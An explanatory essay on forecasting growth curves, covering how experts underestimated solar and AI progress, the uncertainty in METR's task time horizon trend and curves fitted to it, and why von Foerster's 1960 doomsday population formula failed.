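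*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' forecasts with those made by formulas. The experts' forecasts came from expert elicitation, in which researchers question specialists in a structured way and obtain a range of values with probabilities attached. Meng and colleagues used two formulas, Moore's law and Wright's law, to forecast the costs of six energy technologies from various past years, then compared both sets of forecasts with the costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their middle values were closer to it.

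But the formulas, too, underestimated progress in almost every case. Exponential growth bias cannot explain this, since a formula compounds correctly. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces had changed the energy sector, so that costs fell faster than past data implied. Some of the experts' error probably has the same cause. Comparing the experts with a formula helps separate this cause from poor judgement. The error they share is evidence that the trend changed, and only the experts' additional error can come from poor judgement.

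### Forecasts of AI

AI is a recent test of the same kind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about the task time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

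When the survey opened, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. That was still below the experts' forecast, but more than four-fifths of the rise they expected by the end of the year had already happened.

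A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR had measured for 2019 to early 2025. The experts' median on this question therefore matches correct compounding at the older, slower rate, not linear growth.

The experts' longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert predicted eight-hour tasks in 2030, compared with 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. With a seven-month doubling time, a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Even linear growth based on the experts' own figures for 2026 would reach eight hours in the second half of 2028. Taken at face value, then, the experts' medians imply slower than linear growth, although medians from separate questions need not reflect any one person's view, and some experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown.

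An earlier survey, from November and December 2025, asked experts about LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of its hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. It also cautions that the score came from 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but they had solved three different problems between them, so the field had advanced less than the jump in the top score suggests.

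The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants in the institute's 2022 tournament underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, and that superforecasters underestimated it most.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a member of the institute's panel, examines why his own forecasts were too low. He had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, an error close to exponential growth bias. He had also been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something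 halfway between the new pace and the old. This was a reasonable hedge, but it happened to produce forecasts that were too low.

By Todd's count, almost everyone except the heads of AI companies underestimated how fast AI benchmark scores and revenue would grow, while the company heads slightly overestimated it. But most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

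### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasts of economic growth, by contrast, tend to be too high. In *Growth: Now and Forever?*, Ho and Mauro (2014) compared the International Monetary Fund's growth forecasts with actual growth and found that they were too optimistic, more so at longer horizons. Forecasters often expect a country that has recently grown fast to keep doing so, although such spells tend to fade. If an economist projects 7% annual growth for 20 years and the country grows at 4%, the forecast of output in the final year is 77% too high, even though the economist compounded correctly.

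Promises about when a technology will arrive also have a poor record. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled public predictions about AI, four of which failed. The failed predictions were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and that during 2025 AI would write 90% of code, AI agents would join the workforce and AI would become smarter than any human. The successful one was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five predictions are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the site deliberately picks the loudest ones, which are likely to be the boldest. Most of the failures also concern people's jobs or the use of AI at work, which depend on much more than what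 a model can do in a test.

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, their answer moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. In the latest survey, researchers gave a date of 2098 when asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, so wording evidently affects experts' answers as well as students'.

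At the end of 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, put the first general AI system at about 2031. In July 2026 the median was October 2032, so the expected wait was still about six years. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individual forecasters, including three researchers at the AI Futures Project who moved their dates later during 2025. Two of them moved their dates earlier again in 2026. None of the forecast dates has passed, so the forecasts can't yet be judged wrong, but the revisions show that people who forecast fast progress can later decide they expected it too soon.

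### Amara's law

Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California, is supposed to have said that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. This popular saying seems to reconcile the two records. Exponential growth bias could produce this pattern, because a straight line that starts above an exponential curve will eventually fall below it. Participants in the study by Lammers and colleagues made that error over five days.

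Amara's law is an observation without much systematic evidence behind it. It doesn't define the short run, the long run or how to measure a technology's effect, so a believer can fit most outcomes to one half of it or the other. People also remember technologies that disappointed at first and later succeeded, but forget many that only disappointed, which makes the law look more accurate. Solar power and AI benchmark results exceeded forecasts within a few years, when the law implies they should have fallen short. The growth forecasts that Ho and Mauro examined were most inflated at the longest horizons, where the law implies they should have been too low. A fair test would compare forecasts made at the same time for several horizons and include technologies that failed.

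### When the direction of the error is predictable

A planner can check a forecast for exponential growth bias by converting it into a growth rate or doubling time and comparing that with the recent one. The IEA's 2009 scenario implied growth of 12% a year for an industry that had been growing at about 40%. The AI experts' date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks implies that the doubling time will lengthen from seven months to more than two years. If the forecaster gives no reason for such a slowdown, the forecast is probably too low. Asking when the technology will reach a given level, instead of what level it will reach by a given date, may also reduce the bias.

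If a forecast's implied growth rate already matches the recent one, the forecaster has compounded correctly, and knowing about the bias doesn't help. The remaining error depends on whether the rate changes. The panel's forecast for the end of 2026 used a plausible rate that was too slow, while a forecaster who extrapolated processor clock speeds from 2004 used one that was too fast. Raising every technology forecast to correct for human bias would have improved the first forecast and made the second worse.

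## Can a forecaster tell early that a growth curve will bend?

When a technology approaches a ceiling, its growth slows well before it stops, so the data should contain some warning. For a long time, though, the slowdown is smaller than the ordinary noise in the measurements.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see early

The logistic equation has an exact solution:

A(t) = K/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

As before, K is the ceiling and a is the starting growth rate. The curve is steepest at t₀, the date when A reaches half of K. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential Ke^(a(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic curve by this exponential gives 1 − A/K, so the percentage by which the curve is below the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. The table uses the starting growth rate of 0.35 a year from the earlier example.

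| Fraction of ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Growth rate per year | Years until the steepest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.347 | 13.1 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.333 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.315 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.280 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.175 | 0 |

In Farmer and Lafond's solar data, a typical yearly shock was about 15%, so a 10% shortfall from the exponential forecast would look like one slightly disappointing year. The curve's steepest point would still be 6.3 years away, and by then the forecast would be twice the actual level.

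In practice the shortfall is even harder to see, because the forecaster has to estimate the original exponential from the same data. Suppose the ceiling is 100 and the data run from a level of 1 to a level of 10, which takes nearly seven years. An exponential with a growth rate of 0.336 instead of 0.35 passes through both end points and stays within 2.5% of the logistic curve between them. After another 6.3 years, the exponential reaches about 82, while the logistic curve reaches 50.

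Knowing the original exponential exactly would not help much either. If the true level is 10, the shortfall from the exponential implies a ceiling of about 190 when the latest measurement is 5% too high and about 65 when it is 5% too low. A measurement 12% too high lies above the exponential and implies no ceiling.

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted some 35,000 S-curves to artificial data. They varied the error in the data points and the length of the historical period, and tabulated the resulting uncertainty in the ceiling, the growth rate and the midpoint. Their rule of thumb applies to data that cover at least half of the S-curve, with an error below 10% on each point. In the example, a forecaster would meet the first condition only at the steepest point, when the exponential forecast is already twice the actual value. The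 tables also apply only if the curve is logistic, which a forecaster doesn't know when the technology is young.

The date of the steepest point varies less than the ceiling. If the curve starts at 1, it is steepest after 13.1 years with a ceiling of 100 and after 19.7 years with a ceiling of 1,000. A tenfold error in the ceiling moves the date by 6.6 years, which could still ruin a ten-year plan.

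### Epidemics

Epidemics are a useful comparison because they can't infect more people than there are, and researchers understand fairly well how they spread. The standard SIR model divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed (recovered or dead). Infections grow exponentially while nearly everyone is susceptible, then slow as susceptible people become scarce.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, added lockdowns to this model and fitted it to the first months of COVID-19 in Spain. The model described the past accurately, but its predictions were so sensitive to the parameter values that they contradicted one another. The researchers concluded that nobody can calculate with certainty when infections will start to fall until it has happened.

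A press release from CSIC (2020), Spain's national research council, compares this sensitivity to chaotic systems such as the weather, where two slightly different starting points move apart exponentially fast. The conclusion is about precise forecasts, so it does not rule out giving a range of dates with probabilities. But if a well-understood process with a known upper limit is this hard to forecast, a technology whose limit nobody knows is unlikely to be easier. This is one reason some forecasting methods take the limit from physics or the size of a market instead of fitting it to the data.

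### A lasting speed-up or a few good results

An upward bend is also hard to detect early. When several results in a row exceed the trend, growth may have sped up permanently, it may have jumped once and returned to its old pace, or the results may have been lucky. A single large shock can have a lasting effect, as in Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model, so a gap above the old trend line does not prove that the rate has risen. The ratio of the actual level to the old trend keeps growing after an upward bend but stays constant after a single jump.

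A change in growth rate takes time to detect. If the doubling time shortens from seven months to four, the level after six months is only 1.6 times what the old trend would have given, and after a year it is 2.4 times. If measurements could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a forecaster would need at least a year to be reasonably confident that the rate had changed.

People also tend to choose the date of a supposed bend after looking at the data. If they try every starting date and report the one after which growth looks fastest, they will find a speed-up in most noisy series, even if the underlying rate is constant.

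The forecaster's answer also depends on which observations are available. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per AI model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the scores of public models alone could support the view that Anthropic's Mythos was a one-time jump that left the rate of progress unchanged, but that the company's unreleased models rule this out. METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up on such an index but, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), warns that the earlier rate may have been unusually low.

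### How METR estimates a task time horizon

METR's task time horizon is a good test case because people have used it to argue for steady exponential growth, for a speed-up and for an approaching plateau. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to express what AI models can do in terms of human work. Task length has no upper limit, whereas a percentage score cannot rise above 100 and is therefore a poor guide to whether growth is exponential.

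METR has skilled people attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts every task about six times, and a program scores the results. For each model METR fits this equation:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is how much each doubling of task length reduces the log-odds of success. At 50% success, the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 3.6 and β is 0.6, for example, the horizon is 64 minutes at 50% success and about 13 minutes at 80%. This equation also describes an S-shaped curve, but the curve plots a single model's success against task length, so it implies nothing about whether progress over time will level off.

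METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and it doesn't mean the AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

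### The doubling time depends on the window

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The doubling time depended heavily on which models METR included.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
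| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

For models from before 2023, METR used the old estimates in both columns. At the time, the longest horizon in the table was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Another year of growth would bring it to about 19, 37 or 93 hours, depending on the window used to estimate the growth rate.

The doubling time falls steadily as the window shortens, which looks like an upward bend, but this table is weaker evidence of one than it seems. On the old tasks, the 95% range for the doubling time is 162 to 223 days for the whole period and 129 to 211 days since 2023, so these ranges overlap widely. On the new tasks, the range since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, just below the old-task range for the whole period. METR gives no range for the window since 2024.

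Part of the apparent speed-up came from changing the tasks. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones made the trend line steeper, although the models were the same. METR considers the new set an improvement, but acknowledges that it probably measures a slightly different trend.

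In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four types of growth curve to the new data and found that they matched it about equally well. The table shows when AI would reach a 50% success rate under each curve, with 95% ranges, for tasks that take a person a month and tasks that take 125 years.

| Shape of growth | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
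| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Faster than exponential (power law) | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| With a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a version that reaches infinity at a finite date, like the hyperbolic growth described earlier. The data barely changed Moss's starting assumptions about that date, so the data contain almost no information about it. Moss also points out that the ranges in the table are too narrow, because they treat the human completion times as exactly known.

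A longer data series rules out more curve shapes. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. But those years include only the first few reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Moss sees a kink in the trend at around the time these models appeared, and the older data can't show whether growth after the kink is a new exponential or something else.

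### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR's measurements are least certain for the most capable models, which matter most for detecting a bend. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of these and estimated the lengths of the other 26. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% range ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

A few tasks can therefore change the result. According to *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the earlier set had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time, and one or two extra successes would have raised a model's horizon considerably. As models solve nearly all the tasks, METR has to estimate the 50% point beyond most of its data. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

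METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) puts the usual error in a time-horizon estimate at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the latest models. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because their results tend to rise and fall together. Still, the error is large enough to hide a ceiling for a long time. A logistic curve doesn't fall to half of its original exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, so a single METR estimate could miss a slowdown until then. Several estimates together would reveal it sooner, but as *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out, the trend is clear over several years and hard to see over shorter periods.

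METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best when a computer can check the answer, so progress on coding tasks may not carry over to tasks that need judgement.

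### A forecast of a plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic (sigmoid) curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so by this estimate growth had already begun to slow.

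Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason. In their model, an AI's horizon is the product of two parts, one for the base model and one for its ability to reason, and each part follows its own logistic curve. The base part was steepest in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and the reasoning part was expected to be steepest in June 2026. The product of several such curves can keep growing for a long time, because a new component takes off while an older one levels off. This is similar to Kurzweil's account of one approach to computing replacing another, and it has the same weakness. Ge and colleagues expected a plateau unless there was another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then diverged from it.

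The simple logistic curve fitted the horizons far better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues measured these errors in minutes, so a 10% error on a horizon of 170 minutes counts more than ten times as much as an error of a factor of two on GPT-4's five minutes. The logistic curve therefore depends mostly on the latest few models. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal weight to equal proportional errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it. They say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

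Later models have exceeded the simple curve by a wide margin. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the steepest point. METR's old estimates for models released around June 2025 were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, which suggests a ceiling of a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had already reached 289 minutes on the same tasks, although the low end of that estimate's range was 110 minutes. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview.

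The two-part forecast has done little better. At METR's original growth rate, starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the data, the time horizon would have reached about six hours by early July 2026, when the two forecasts were due to diverge. Opus 4.6 had passed that level months earlier. After June the reasoning part could at most double, so the forecast's ceiling would be about 12 hours unless the base part still had a long way to grow. Mythos Preview was probably above that ceiling. The new task set raised some estimates, but not enough to explain the difference.

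These results are evidence against a plateau at a few hours, but not against a much higher one. If the ceiling were 1,000 hours, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be only 1.6% below the exponential, a gap far too small for METR's tests to detect.

### Is the scale itself straight?

A bend in the chart could also come from the measure. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's equation assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and estimated its shape from the data.

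They found that difficulty rises roughly in a straight line over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Their method predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did on all 12 measures they used, mostly because it gave better estimates for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes.

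They also found that repeated attempts add less information than their number suggests. When one model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. A sixth attempt at the same task therefore adds far less information than an attempt at a new one.

These findings don't overturn the exponential trend, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge it. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and the rescaled estimates almost exactly matched METR's original horizons. The flat stretch covers too small a part of the range to change the overall trend.

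They warn that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again over some range of task lengths, a small gain in ability could raise horizons sharply, and a forecaster would see the curve bend upward. If difficulty instead rises steeply, the curve would appear to plateau. Chalmers's point that an explosion on one scale may be absent on another thus applies even within a single chart if the scale changes along the way.

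### Data that would separate the possibilities

More measurements of the same kind would settle some of this. Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026. By May 2027 it would be 52 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 128 hours with a four-month one. If each estimate could be off by a factor of two, these forecasts would still overlap. By May 2028 the forecasts would be 172 and 1,024 hours, which would not overlap even with that error. A plateau near 16 hours would also be distinguishable from both by then. If growth were faster than exponential, the measured doubling time would keep getting shorter.

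This requires tasks that take people weeks or months, and paying enough people to complete them is expensive. Testing older models that are still available on the same new tasks would show whether a bend came from the models or from the tasks. Results with reasoning switched off would test Ge and colleagues' explanation, since they expect the base part to have levelled off. Forecasters would also have to publish their curves, and the starting date of their data, before the new results came in.

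Records of real work could show whether the trend holds outside METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. If we assume typical lengths of three and six hours for the two groups and apply METR's equation, the 50% horizon rose from about 54 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17.

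This calculation is weakly supported, because it uses only two points per month and its 80% figures are far below the tasks that OpenAI reported. The figures do agree with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which Ramez Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. A forecaster who used OpenAI's records could therefore report rapid growth or very little, depending on the success rate they chose. The records may also understate progress, because researchers may give agents harder or messier work as the agents improve.

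## What happened to past forecasts that assumed accelerating growth?

METR's data cover about seven years, too short a period to distinguish faster-than-exponential growth from a series of ordinary exponentials. Older forecasts of accelerating growth are easier to judge because decades of later data exist. The most famous one gave an exact date, Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

### World population and 13 November 2026

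Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science* in November 1960. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as in the logistic curve. The three researchers suggested that humans might be an exception. Because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population might deal with dangers better and therefore grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

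N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. This is the hyperbolic formula with a feedback strength of about 1.01, so the growth rate rises almost in proportion to the population. The typical error on the 24 estimates was about 7%. Each doubling takes about half the time remaining until the final date, so the doubling time was about 34 years in 1960. Shendruk (2026) calculated in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the doubling time would have fallen to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

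The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), points out that von Foerster's paper gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years either way. That range runs until 2032, but the forecast is still wrong, because with a final date of 2032 the formula would give more than 30 billion people today.

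The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

For three decades the formula's population figures were, if anything, slightly too low. In 1962 the demographer Harold Dorn wrote that the prediction would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable (The Week, *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026). But the formula was more accurate than most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, according to the historian Alan MacEachern's essay *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (SciTechDaily, 2026). Stuart Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population did not fall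 below the formula's figures until about 1993.

The formula gives about 480 billion people for July 2026. Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026) reports a US Census Bureau estimate of 8.2 billion for that month, and Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reports a United Nations estimate of about 8.3 billion.

Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023) shows that the growth rate peaked at 2.3% a year in 1963, long before 1993, and is now 0.9%. Between 1960 and 1975, population grew by 2.0% a year while the formula predicted 1.7%, so population got ahead of the forecast. Between 1975 and 1990, it grew by 1.8% a year while the formula predicted 2.3%, but the earlier lead hid this shortfall in the totals. Someone comparing growth rates could have seen the forecast failing more than a decade before someone comparing totals.

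### The assumption that failed

The formula assumes that a larger population always grows faster. As Cohen told Gibbs, von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Cooperation can reduce deaths through medicine and better farming, but once death rates are low, population growth can accelerate further only if birth rates rise. Instead, the global birth rate has fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level.

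Population growth peaked three years after the paper was published, too soon for its warning to have had much to do with the slowdown, although the birth rate did halve, as the paper had recommended.

Demographers objected at the time that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, a limit the formula reaches in the spring of 2025. A more realistic limit is growth of 4% a year, which few countries have ever exceeded for long without immigration. The formula passes that rate for the whole world in 2002. A sceptic in 1960 could therefore have shown that the formula would fail by about 2002, but not that growth would peak in 1963.

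Von Foerster and his colleagues said population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. Although this claim was conditional, they also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years. As support, they calculated that Charlemagne, using the same equation and the evidence of his time, would have been within 300 years of their date, and Napoleon within 30. The convergence of these estimates shows that the pattern had been consistent up to 1958, but it is not evidence that the cause of the pattern would last.

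### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) offers an economic explanation. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so an invention can benefit a whole society regardless of its size, and a larger society has more potential inventors. If each person is equally likely to invent something, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Kremer adds Thomas Malthus's assumption that better technology increases the population rather than income per person. Population then grows in step with technology, so its growth rate is also proportional to its size. This corresponds to a feedback strength of 1, almost exactly the value that von Foerster and his colleagues had found.

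Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The regions that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. This supports the direction of the effect more than its exact form, because there are only a few such regions and they differed in crops, animals and climate.

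Kremer's rule that the population growth rate is proportional to population describes the broad rise up to 1950 much better than it describes individual millennia. DeLong (1998) summarises Kremer's population series, which has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 50 million in 1000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 265 million in the year 1000. Growth averaged about 0.028% a year from 10,000 BC to 1000 BC and 0.044% from the year 1 to the year 1000. Average population was about 12 times larger in the later period, so strict proportionality would have made growth 12 times faster, but it was only 1.6 times faster.

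### One curve or several

Hanson (2000) described the history of world output as a sequence of exponential modes instead of one accelerating curve. In each mode, output grows at a constant rate until a faster mode takes over. World output doubled roughly every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Hanson suggested that another such change might come within a century, and that the economy might then double in a matter of days. He called this only weak evidence, which is reasonable because it extrapolates from two transitions.

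Over a long enough period, a series of ever faster exponentials looks like a hyperbola, but the two imply different forecasts. On a hyperbola, the growth rate climbs gradually, so a forecaster should see acceleration before it becomes extreme. In Hanson's series of exponentials, the growth rate can stay steady for centuries and then rise quickly. A long steady period is therefore evidence against the hyperbola, but it is little help in predicting when the next exponential will begin.

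Roodman's 2020 paper, the source of the growth equation used above, added random shocks with lasting effects to hyperbolic growth. The model therefore gives a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047, instead of a single date.

Roodman took the result as a sign of instability rather than expecting infinite output, and showed that a version of the model with natural resources can also collapse. Even as a rough guide, 2047 looks early. He estimates the feedback strength at about 0.55. On a hyperbola, the time left until infinity is 1 divided by the product of the feedback strength and the current growth rate, so a smooth path to 2047 would require the world economy to grow almost 9% a year in 2026, compared with its actual rate of about 3%.

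### How good are the ancient figures?

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so DeLong had to estimate it. From 1820 on, he used Angus Maddison's estimates of output per person. For earlier periods, Hanson explains, DeLong took a simple relation between population growth and output per person that seemed to hold from about 1850 to 1950 and applied it as far back as one million BC.

Ancient output in this series is therefore calculated from ancient population, so finding that output accelerated in a similar way adds little to the finding that population did. The population figures are also educated guesses. In a version of the paper published by Equitable Growth, DeLong cautions that agreement between authorities' estimates does not make them correct.

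The basic finding that growth sped up holds even if the early data are weak. If the figure of 4 million people in 10,000 BC were ten times too high, average growth up to the year 1 would have been about 0.06% a year instead of 0.04%, which is still tiny by modern standards. But the estimates are too rough to show how growth changed within those ten millennia, and a forecaster needs to know that to choose between a smooth curve and a series of steps, or to calculate a date.

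### A century and a half of steady growth

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson considers whether world output could be growing by more than 30% a year by 2100, which he calls "explosive growth". At that pace output would double in less than three years. He finds two conflicting trends. Growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, then only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, and continuing that pattern would bring 30% within decades. But the best data, which cover output per person in the leading economies, show growth of about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up.

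Davidson explains both trends with the same feedback. For most of history, more ideas produced more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose, which broke the link from output to population. Growth then stayed roughly steady because the number of researchers kept rising while new ideas became harder to find. On this account, the doomsday equation and the projections of explosive output both failed because rising output stopped producing faster population growth.

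The explanation fits the timing well, although Davidson knew the outcome when he chose it. If it is right, even steady growth depends on a growing number of researchers. The United Nations expects population growth to slow further this century, and growth in output per person would then slow too. Davidson also argues that if AI could do people's work, including research, the old feedback could return.

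Economists mostly expect that growth will neither explode nor stall. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that average growth in output per person up to 2100 would stay below 5% a year. The experts saw growth rates only for the 20th century and were not asked about extreme outcomes, so the survey is weak evidence about them. Davidson gives more weight to the steady trend for the near future and more to the long acceleration for distant dates. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation is also plausible.

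### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus considers the claim that rapid progress in computing will eventually make the whole economy accelerate, and looks for early signs of this in economic statistics. Whether the economy accelerates depends on how easily computing can replace other things.

Suppose computing, the fastest-improving part of the economy, becomes ten times cheaper. If people respond by buying 20 times as much, its share of total spending doubles, and its progress matters more to overall growth. If they buy only five times as much, its share halves, and its progress matters less. Similarly, if machines can easily replace workers in production, the owners of capital should receive a growing share of income, and productivity should grow faster and faster.

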